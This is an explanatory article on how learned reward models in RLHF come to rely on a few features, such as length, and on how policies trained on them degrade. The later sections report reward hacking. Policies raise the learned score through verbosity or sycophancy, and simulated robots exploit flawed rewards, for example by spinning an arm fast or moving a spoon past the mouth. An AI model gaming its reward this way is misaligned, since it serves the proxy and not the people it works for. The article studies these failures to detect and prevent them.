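# Detecting collapse and narrow feature reliance in learned reward models

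## What does it mean for a learned reward model to collapse?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers train the reward model on comparisons between responses, made by people or other AI systems. They then use its scores to train a second network, called the policy, which is usually a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is practical because most people can tell which of two answers helped them more, though few could write a formula for helpfulness.

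"Collapse" can refer to several different failures of a reward model. The model's internal representation of responses may lose detail. Its score may come to depend on one or two properties of a response, such as length, regardless of what else the network represents. The score may also barely vary between responses. A reward model can have one of these faults without the others, so testing for one does not show whether the others are present.

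### How preference pairs become a score

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Lambert gives a typical example in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains the colour by Rayleigh scattering, the other attributes it to "the atmosphere and stuff", and an annotator picks the first. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of perhaps five or eight points, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

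To build the network, developers usually take a pretrained language model and remove the layer that predicts the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The prompt and response pass through the remaining layers as one sequence, and the top layer produces a vector for each token. The vector at the last token is the hidden state, h. A new linear layer, the reward head, holds one weight for each entry of h. With w for the list of weights, the score is

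r = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

Some versions add a constant to the score. The standard recipe discards the outputs at every token before the last, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, so only information that reaches the last token's vector can affect the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear predictor on its last hidden layer. It was trained for a single pass over the preference data because longer training gave worse results.

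Usually training adjusts the head and the layers beneath it together. There are exceptions. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a one-billion-parameter language model and trains only a small two-layer head on its 2,048-entry hidden state. Preference training cannot damage the hidden state in that design, since no update reaches it, yet the head can still settle on a few of the features it finds there. (A feature, here, is a direction in the hidden state that carries information about the response.)

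The usual training loss comes from a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is then

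L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored two answers to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. A short, accurate answer received 1.23, and a longer, less accurate one about protein synthesis received −0.92. The difference is 2.15, so the probability that a judge prefers the short answer under the Bradley–Terry model is σ(2.15) ≈ 0.90. With the short answer labelled as preferred, the loss is 0.11. It would be 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 2.26 if the label favoured the long answer.

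Adding 100 to both scores would change none of these figures, because only the difference between the scores matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. How strongly a pair affects the network during training also depends on the difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weighting factor as 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.5 for a tie and about 0.10 for the mitochondria pair.

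The loss does not depend on why the two scores differ. The short answer about mitochondria was both more accurate and more concise, so the loss is 0.11 whether the network had learned to reward accuracy, brevity or both. As Huo and colleagues observe, the two scores are not enough to tell which it had learned.

### How the policy uses the score

The simplest use of a reward model is to generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Policy training goes further and changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Its usual objective is to maximise

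E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref the reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when policy and reference agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving away.

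Suppose the reference model gives each of the two mitochondria answers a probability of one half, and the policy moves to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.37, and the expected score rises by 0.86. At β = 1 this policy is close to optimal, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the long answer a probability of less than one in a billion. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives a highest-scoring response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question on which people split 51% to 49%. A policy that maximises the score alone gives the majority's answer every time, even if the reward model has captured the split exactly.

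The penalty limits how far the policy can move but doesn't change the score. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the qualities this single number has to represent. If it mainly represents length, the policy can easily raise it by writing longer responses. In reward hacking, the policy raises the learned score without improving the qualities it is meant to represent, or while making them worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list wordiness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user for its own sake) among its common forms in language models.

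### What can collapse

In representational collapse, the hidden-state vectors for different responses vary along only a few directions, or not at all, even though each vector may have thousands of entries. Researchers often describe this as a low effective rank, which is a count of the directions in use.

Narrow reliance is a fault in which the score depends on only a few attributes, regardless of what else the hidden state contains. An attribute is a property of a response that people can name and measure, such as correctness or length. The worst case is reliance on a spurious attribute, which correlates with the preference labels in the training data but does not make a response good.

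Score collapse means that a reward model gives different responses nearly the same score. The model can still rank responses correctly. For example, if every good response scores 0.001 higher than every bad one, the model orders all such pairs correctly, but its Bradley–Terry loss is 0.6926, barely lower than the 0.6931 it would get by giving every response the same score.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a policy's training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores given to a policy's responses to a prompt. When it is low, the training objective is nearly flat and the policy hardly changes. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times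 longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. Their proof of that comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every response, but their experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it.

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so reward models must be put on a common scale before their variances can be compared. The same reward model can also separate one policy's responses well but barely separate another's, so score collapse is a property of a reward model together with a source of responses.

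These faults are all related to the variance of the score, which is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state over some set of responses. Representational collapse concerns only Σ, while narrow reliance concerns the direction of w and which attributes lie along it. Score collapse occurs when wᵀΣw is small. If the hidden state does not vary at all, Σ is zero and the score must be constant. But a constant score does not imply a constant hidden state. If the head has tiny weights, or points in a direction where the hidden state does not vary, the score will barely vary even when the hidden state varies in many other directions.

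Three similar terms describe failures of models other than reward models. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for a policy that disregards minority preferences. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes "mode collapse" as a policy getting stuck in a limited set of outputs. "Model collapse" is the decay of models trained on data that earlier models generated. "Reward collapse" does concern reward models, but *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) uses it for a different pattern, in which training on rankings leads to the same distribution of scores for every prompt. Responses to any one prompt can still receive widely spaced scores.

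### Two reward models that come apart

A small invented example can show the difference between the hidden state and the score. Suppose responses have exactly four attributes: correctness, relevance, clarity and length. The attributes are statistically independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1, so a length of 1 means one standard deviation longer than average. Correctness, relevance and clarity contribute equally to a response's quality, and length has no effect on it.

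Model A keeps all four attributes in its hidden state, one in each entry. They vary equally and independently, so the effective rank is 4, the maximum. The model's head is (0, 0, 0, 2), so the score is twice the length and the other three attributes don't affect it. Preference data in which annotators mostly chose the longer answer could produce a head like this.

Model B's hidden state varies along only one direction. The position along that direction is the sum of correctness, relevance and clarity, divided by √3 to keep the variance at 1. The head applies a weight of 1 to this value. The hidden state has an effective rank of 1 and retains no information about length or about how the three good attributes differ from one another.

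| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | correctness, relevance, clarity, length | (correctness + relevance + clarity)/√3 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 1 |
| Score | 2 × length | (correctness + relevance + clarity)/√3 |
| Variance of the score | 4 | 1 |
| Random pairs in the right order | 50% | 100% |

One response is a standard deviation above average in correctness and relevance, average in clarity, and a standard deviation shorter than average. Another is a standard deviation below average in correctness, average in relevance and clarity, and a standard deviation longer than average. The first is plainly better. Model B scores them 1.15 and −0.58, which corresponds to an 85% probability that a judge prefers the first. Model A scores them −2 and 2, which corresponds to a probability under 2%. Over random pairs, Model A does no better than chance because length is independent of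 quality.

A rich hidden state therefore does not ensure a broad score, and a score can be good even when the hidden state is one-dimensional. Neither model has score collapse. Model A's score is useless but varies more widely than Model B's, so it would be easier to optimise.

Both models are exaggerated, but each resembles something in the literature. For Model A, *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) argues that most RLHF pipelines compress a rich hidden state into one score and leave the remaining information unused. This is a weaker claim than saying the score depends on a spurious attribute, but it does mean that the information in the hidden state is a poor guide to what the score reflects.

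Model B has a closer parallel in ordinary regression, where a network predicts a numerical target. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks on six datasets and tracked the vectors in the last layer before the output. When the target was a single number, such as a person's age from a photograph or a car's speed from a camera image, the vectors collapsed towards a line while error on test data fell. The vectors did not collapse without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A linear head that outputs one number needs only one direction, which makes the collapse less surprising. But these networks minimised squared error on known targets, and the study did not include reward models trained on preference pairs. Its results make Model B plausible but do not show that real reward models collapse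 this way.

### Why measure both the hidden state and the score

Effective rank depends only on the hidden state, so it cannot detect a fault in the head or its repair. Replacing Model A's head with (1, 1, 1, 0) makes the model rank every pair correctly, but its effective rank stays at 4.

The same gap affects subtler analyses of the hidden state. Huo and colleagues group the hidden states of labelled responses by attributes such as harmlessness and correctness, compute the centre of each group, and treat a new response's nearness to a centre as a sign that its score relies on that attribute. This calculation leaves out the head, so in Model A a response could lie very close to the centre for correctness even though correctness has no weight in the score. The distances were still useful as a measure of confidence. Excluding responses far from every centre from policy training raised the policy's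 win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas excluding the same number at random gave 54.3%.

Tests of the score have the opposite limitation. A network that kept correctness, relevance and clarity in separate entries and weighted them equally would give every response the same score as Model B, so no experiment on the scores could tell the two models apart.

The difference shows up if, for example, a developer later wants a reward model for correctness alone. The richer network needs only a new head, and so does Model A, provided the new labels do not favour length again. Model B's hidden state has a correlation of only 0.58 with correctness. If the attributes are normally distributed, no linear head on it can order more than about 70% of random pairs correctly. Doing better requires retraining the layers underneath.

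Rank alone is an inconsistent warning sign in deep reinforcement learning, where networks estimate the value of an agent's situation. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that several studies saw performance decline as representations became low-rank, and that a very small rank at the end of training identifies agents that have failed to fit their task. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found the correlation only in restricted settings, such as one learning algorithm with a fixed architecture. Its experiments also raised the rank in several ways, including changing the activation function and adding a loss term, without improving the agents' performance. Value networks are not reward models, so the parallel is loose, but these results are still a reason to inspect a reward model more closely when its rank is very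 low, and to be cautious about counting a higher rank as an improvement until the score has changed too.

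## Why does training on preferences favour a few features?

A reward model might use only a little of the available information about a response for several reasons. Attributes often go together in the training data, so many different ways of scoring responses fit the labels equally well. The learning signal also fades once a single feature separates chosen responses from rejected ones. One direction in the hidden state is enough to produce the score, and the hidden state may lose information from pretraining during fine-tuning. Direct evidence from reward models is strongest for correlated attributes. The other explanations rest mainly on theory and on experiments with classifiers and regression networks.

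### Correlated attributes leave the reward open

Suppose the chosen response in every training pair is one standard deviation more correct and one standard deviation longer than the rejected one. A score of the form a × correctness + b × length then differs by a + b in every pair. The weights (a, b) = (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give a difference of 2 and a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.13, although the first gives no weight to length and the last gives none to correctness. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish these scores. Only responses that are long and wrong, or short and right, can show which one the model has learned.

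This problem is an instance of underdetermination. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analysed it using causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. A reward model has to predict outcomes for treatments that no annotator received, because the policy will write responses that are not in the dataset.

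Three conditions are enough to make this possible. The recorded label must be the one the annotator would give to that pair. No hidden factor may influence both which texts an annotator sees and which texts they prefer. And every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing, which is a condition called positivity. The preference rates then fix the difference between two rewards:

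R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that annotators prefer response y to response y′ for prompt x.

Positivity can't realistically hold for exact texts, because almost no response appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features captures everything that affects the reward, and require only that every combination of those features can appear. Real data come close to violating even this. Complete answers usually need some length, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. If two features always occur together, their effects can't be separated, and if they usually do, separating them takes a lot of data.

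Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on Bradley–Terry reward models. They used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with separate ratings from 0 to 5 for each response's truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, used it to label the pairs, and built training sets in which the two ratings correlated to different degrees. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

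| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy falls by less than two points in the middle column, so an ordinary test set would barely reveal the problem, but it falls by almost seven in the last column. The correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the row for 0.6 is close to what a developer using the dataset would get. Some of the loss has another cause, because even the model trained on uncorrelated ratings did about five points worse on the negatively correlated pairs. Both attributes counted towards the true reward, so the experiment concerns the wrong balance between two good attributes rather than reliance on a spurious one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the result as a statistical difficulty that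 unlimited data could in principle overcome, since every combination of ratings could still occur. They also cite Tien and colleagues, who found similar confusion between causes in experiments with simulated robots.

Hidden factors cause a related failure. When people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, their aims influence both the prompts and the judgements. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset, annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another set, designed to elicit harmful behaviour, for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model that took the annotator's aim as an input. They tested these models on crossed cases, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set judged for helpfulness, using synthetic labels from earlier work. When the aim matched the type of prompt in every training example, all three models scored just under 55% on the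 crossed cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data included more crossed cases.

A reward model can also pick up a spurious attribute that annotators ignored. If training starts from equal scores, the first update changes the weight on each attribute in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Length therefore gains weight if the chosen responses are longer on average, whatever the reason. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can pick up a spurious attribute. The attribute may differ on average between chosen and rejected responses, or its difference within pairs may correlate with differences in attributes that matter. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from it does not remove them.

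Their theory concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same logistic loss directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. The theory assumes that the logarithm of a response's probability is linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt, and that training stays close to its starting point. The second assumption explains why the result does not contradict Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. With the right features, unlimited data and unrestricted training, a Bradley–Terry model would eventually remove the weight on length if length had no effect on the labels. Training that stops early or penalises movement from the starting point may not remove it.

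Labels from several people can help if their biases differ. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) proved that the factors all annotators rely on can be recovered if the annotators' rewards are linear in the underlying factors and vary enough. These shared factors are the true ones only if every annotator uses all of the true factors and no spurious factor influences every annotator. If every annotator favours longer answers, for example, the labels alone cannot show whether length is a genuine part of quality.

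### One strong feature can weaken the signal for the others

Underdetermination leaves several scores open, and the way gradient descent works affects which of them a network learns. Let m be the margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which is where the weighting factor described earlier comes from. With a linear head, m = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), so the gradient for the weight on entry k of the hidden state is

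∂L/∂w_k = −(1 − σ(m)) · d_k,

where d_k is the difference between the two responses in that entry. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the same for every feature. Once any feature has produced a large margin on a pair, that pair contributes little to learning about the rest.

| Margin | 1 − σ(margin) | Reduction from a margin of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | none |
| 1 | 0.269 | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 0.119 | 4.2-fold |
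| 3 | 0.047 | 11-fold |
| 4 | 0.018 | 28-fold |

Suppose the model learns early that longer responses are usually preferred, and length alone gives a pair a margin of 4. Correctness might separate the same two responses just as well, but the gradient for learning it from that pair is now 28 times smaller than at the start of training.

Pairs in which the shorter response wins have the opposite effect. At a margin of −4 the factor is 0.982, almost double its starting value, so a few such pairs can maintain a training signal for correctness. Suppose that length always differs by the same amount and agrees with the label in a fraction p of pairs, while correctness agrees in all of them. A head that uses only length minimises its loss when σ of its margin equals p on the pairs where length agrees. The average factor for correctness is then 2p(1 − p). If length agrees with the label in 99% of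 pairs, the signal for correctness is about 25 times weaker than at the start. At 90% it is 2.8 times weaker, and at 70% only 1.2 times. The 28-fold reduction therefore applies to individual pairs, and the overall signal weakens that much only when length almost always agrees with the label.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It assumed only one data point per class and concluded that networks learn frequent features at the expense of rare ones, however informative the rare ones are. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a fuller account in *Gradient Starvation*. In their simplest example, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. When a small shift opened a narrow gap between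 the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. It still did so with longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or a different optimiser.

In their proof, Pezeshki and colleagues approximated the network as a linear function of its parameters, which is accurate for very wide networks. They split the training data into separate directions, each with a strength s, and wrote z for the trained network's response to a direction. Direction 1 starves direction 2 if making direction 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to direction 2, or in symbols, if dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0. They proved that this happens with two directions when the loss is cross-entropy with weight decay, direction 1 is stronger, and training examples mix the two.

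The proof covers a reward model made of a linear head on a frozen hidden state. Reward-model training is logistic regression on score differences, so its loss is a binary cross-entropy, and this model is exactly linear in its parameters, so the proof needs no linear approximation. But Pezeshki and colleagues worked with classifiers, and their results do not show how much of a large reward model's reliance on length comes from gradient starvation, so this explanation is still a conjecture for such models.

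Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of networks to learn easily extracted features before more complicated ones, and often to stop there. In a language model, how easily a feature can be extracted depends partly on how prominent pretraining has made it in the hidden state. In the earlier example, correctness and length always differed together. If the hidden state represents length on a scale three times as large as correctness, the gradient for length's weight is also three times as large. A head whose weights start at zero then gives length three times the weight of correctness. Combined with the larger scale, this makes length's contribution nine times as large, or 90% of every margin, even though correctness predicts the labels equally well.

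Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation can help if the dominant feature stays reliable, because it keeps a network from fitting weak features that are only noise. The dominant feature is less likely to stay reliable for a reward model than for most classifiers, because training the policy changes the responses the reward model has to score.

Their remedy is spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, which for a reward model would give the loss

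L = −log σ(m) + (λ/2)m².

With the penalty at λ = 0.1, the loss on a pair considered on its own is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. At a margin of 4, the penalty pushes the margin down with a gradient of size 0.4, while the ranking loss pushes it up with a gradient of only 0.018. If the difference in length is large in some pairs and small in others, a single weight on length makes the margin too large in the former and too small in the latter. The model can then lower its loss by using other features to even out the margins. In the linearised network, the penalty exactly cancels the terms through which training on one direction affects another. In the example with points in a plane, the penalty made the network use both coordinates again.

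Spectral decoupling does not solve underdetermination. If correctness and length differ by the same amount in every pair, the margin is a + b, and the penalty depends only on this sum, not on how it is split between a and b. Despite its name, spectral decoupling also does not directly constrain the spectrum of the hidden state, unlike a decorrelation penalty.

### A single output needs only one direction

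The theory behind a one-dimensional hidden state like Model B's began with work on classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven datasets and kept training after the training error had reached zero. The last-layer vectors for each class converged to a single point, a pattern called neural collapse.

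Andriopoulos and colleagues call the regression version neural regression collapse. For a network that predicts n numbers, it has three properties:

1. The hidden states converge to the n directions in which they vary most.
2. They also converge to the space that the n weight vectors of the last layer span.
3. The lengths of these weight vectors and the angles between them take a form that depends on the covariance of the targets.

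When n = 1, properties 1 and 2 mean that all hidden states lie on a line parallel to the weight vector w. Property 3 adds no constraint, since there is only one weight vector.

Their explanation uses the unconstrained feature model, which ignores the lower layers and treats each hidden state as a vector that training can set freely. With y_i for the target of example i and b for a constant, the loss for one output is

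½ · mean(w·h_i + b − y_i)² + ½λ_H · mean‖h_i‖² + ½λ_W‖w‖².

Any hidden state h_i is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part does not affect w·h_i, so it increases the penalty without improving the prediction, and it must be zero at the minimum. Without a penalty (λ_H = λ_W = 0), the perpendicular part can take any value, and the theory no longer predicts a collapse. If λ_H·λ_W exceeds the variance of the targets, the best solution sets w and every hidden state to zero, and the network predicts the average target for every input.

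Although the theory is for squared error, part of the argument also applies to the ranking loss. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the hidden state h only through w·h, so removing the part of h perpendicular to w lowers the penalty without changing the loss. In the unconstrained feature model, the hidden states of a reward model therefore also lie on a line at the minimum. If each response appears in only one pair, all chosen responses share one hidden state at the minimum and all rejected responses share another. This result does not cover new responses. The unconstrained feature model is also a large simplification, because a real network cannot set each hidden state freely, and ordinary weight decay penalises the weights rather than the hidden states.

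The length of training is another reason for doubt. Andriopoulos and colleagues list 1.5 million passes over the data for one robot dataset of 1,000 examples. Developers often train a reward model for a single pass, as with the Nemotron-Cascade model. Weight decay has little effect in such a short run. For example, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the usual form shrinks the weights by only 0.1% over 1,000 steps.

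*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested classifiers for neural collapse by tracking the spread of hidden states within each class. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps, either for an image network on two datasets or for BERT-Base, a small pretrained language model, on two text datasets. BERT-Base was a classifier rather than a reward model, but its training was closer to a reward model's than the long runs in the regression studies were.

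*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) reports the regression version of collapse in several layers below the last one, in both simple layered networks and image networks. In one dataset, the four targets were all running times of the same program, so they were nearly one quantity, and the hidden states collapsed to one direction rather than four. On a driving dataset, collapse required enough weight decay, although networks with less weight decay also reached low training and test error.

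Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* that strong dropout or greater depth can also cause collapse, even with little or no weight decay. Their main measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where the hidden states lie, even if they lie on a curved surface. For example, a curve that winds through a plane has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it spreads over two linear directions. They estimate intrinsic dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

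Test error was high when the hidden states had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. If the hidden states vary in only one way, for example, the network cannot reproduce targets that vary in two independent ways. With plenty of clean data, error kept falling as the dimension of the hidden states rose above that of the targets, but with few examples or noisy targets, error was lowest when the two dimensions were about equal, because the network used the extra dimensions to fit noise.

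This need not conflict with Rangamani and Unal's finding of only a small gap between training and test error in their collapsed networks, because both errors can be high even when the gap is small. In the 2025 study by Andriopoulos and colleagues, overly compressed networks did badly on both training and test data, and Rangamani and Unal saw the same when they made weight decay too strong.

Every dataset in the main part of the intrinsic-dimension study had at least two targets, but a reward model has only one. Its hidden states can therefore lie on a line and still produce any score, so the study's explanation for high error does not apply. Preference labels are also noisy, and fewer dimensions sometimes helped when labels were noisy. Collapse onto a line would not explain narrow reliance either, as Model B shows.

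### Fine-tuning may discard what pretraining stored

A pretrained language model represents many things that preference labels don't record, such as a text's topic, its language and the facts it states. Preference training may destroy some of this information. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is −(1 − σ(m))w with respect to the chosen response's hidden state and (1 − σ(m))w with respect to the rejected response's, so both gradients lie along w. The loss therefore doesn't reward keeping information in other directions, but it doesn't directly penalise it either.

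Information could still disappear as a side effect. All responses pass through the same weights, so an update that moves one hidden state along w can move others in unrelated directions. Weight decay also shrinks any part of the network that the loss does not maintain. Rangamani and Unal define a collapsed layer as one that contains information about the target and nothing else. In a reward model, such a layer would retain only the score. Their regression networks approximately reached this state, but none was a language model fine-tuned on preferences, so for reward models this is a conjecture. The possibility of such a loss is one reason to train a reward model to generate text at the same time.

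A developer could test whether preference training removes information from the hidden state by training linear classifiers to detect correctness, topic and other attributes from that state, once before and once after preference training. Lower accuracy afterwards would mean that information had been lost, or at least had become harder for a linear head to use.

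## What does an optimiser do to a reward that rests on few features?

Policy training can produce answers much longer than those in an ordinary test set, so a reward model's reliance on length may cause harm that its test accuracy did not show. The harm depends on what the answers lose as they get longer and on how far training moves the policy from its starting point.

### When the score omits something of value

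In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a user who values L attributes of the world and an agent that maximises a proxy for the user's true value. The proxy counts only J of those attributes, where J is less than L. They derive conditions under which continued optimisation of any such proxy drives the true value arbitrarily low.

The model assumes that the user always wants more of every attribute and that the attributes compete for limited resources. Once the agent has used all the resources, it can increase the counted attributes only by reducing the omitted ones. The result also requires that the agent never stops optimising and that the omitted attributes can fall far enough to outweigh any gain.

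Suppose a policy divides 10 units of effort between an answer's correctness c and its length l, so c + l = 10. The answer's true value is 2√c + √l, so each extra unit of effort on either attribute adds less than the one before. The reward model's score is just l.

| Length l | Correctness c | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 6.87 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 7.07 |
| 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.87 |
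| 8 | 2 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Moving effort from correctness (c) to length (l) adds value at a rate of 1/(2√l) and removes it at a rate of 1/√c. At l = 0.5 these rates are 0.71 and 0.32, so a longer answer is better. The rates are equal at l = 2, where the true value peaks. Beyond that, more length lowers the true value, and at l = 9 the rates are 0.17 and 1.00. The score rises throughout. By l = 4.2 it is more than eight times its starting level, but the answer is worth no more than at the start. The true value can't fall below 3.16 in this example, but if the first term were 2 log c, it would fall without limit as c approached zero.

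A score that gives correctness some weight can do much less damage. The score √c + 2√l swaps the true weights, but it is highest at l = 8, where the true value is still 5.66. With equal weights, √c + √l is highest at l = 5, where the true value is 6.71. The diminishing returns in these scores provide the protection. A linear score such as c + 2l also gives correctness some weight, but it is highest at l = 10.

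Between l = 0.5 and l = 2, true value rises with length. A length-only score would therefore rank every pair of answers in that range correctly and reach 100% accuracy on a test set of such answers.

Language models may not meet the assumption about shared resources. They have no fixed amount of effort to divide among attributes, and a longer answer can be more correct because it has room for more of the facts. A policy that still answers badly can also improve in several ways at once. Attributes are more likely to compete when a response has a length limit, since words used for flattery then leave less room for explanation. The assumption that users always want more of every attribute is also doubtful. Beyond some point, extra length annoys users, so a policy can make its answers worse by lengthening them even if they remain just as correct.

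### High test accuracy and poor policies

Experiments with simulated robots show the same combination of an accurate reward model and a bad policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot must feed a person with a spoon and scratch an itch on a person's arm, respectively.

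Each task has a known true reward. Tien and colleagues took a policy trained on that reward and replaced some of its actions with random ones to produce 324 recordings of good and bad behaviour. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of recordings and trained a small reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
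|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the poor policy than for the successful one, so the training algorithm did not cause the poor performance. In Reacher, the totals were 45.0 for the poor policy and 3.4 for the successful one.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model's inputs included distractor features, such as joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. Rotation speed correlated slightly and positively with the true reward in the recordings, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. By spinning much faster than in any recording, the policy turned this small weight into a large reward. Success improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, and it fell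 almost in proportion to the number they left in.

Removing distractors did not help in the Feeding task, because the problem there came from a relevant feature. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

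In another version of Feeding, which is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, Tien and colleagues hid all information about the food from the reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% in the matching run with that information. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information harmed the reward model rather than the policy's ability to do the task.

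Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher. A larger reward model was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded behaviour (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.707 against 0.598), so a developer who compared the two only on the recordings would have picked the wrong one.

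Narrow reliance did little harm in another task, where a simulated animal has to run. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed. When trained on 7,140 or more pairs, the learned reward ranked policies in roughly the same order as the true reward.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six small grid-world tasks to study the problem when the reward model learns only from a fixed set of recordings. In three of them, the agent has to reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. Agents in the recordings that succeed walk straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success, even though the water would also be still if the agent stopped elsewhere. In the other three, a misleading cue such as the colour of a key coincides with the goal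 in 90% of training environments but not in testing.

Results varied widely between runs. In a task with a strip of lava to cross, standard preference learning gave an average return of 8.7 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. According to Chen and colleagues, methods differed mainly in how often a run learned the misleading goal. Underdetermination would produce this pattern, because the data would fit more than one reward and chance would determine which one a run learned.

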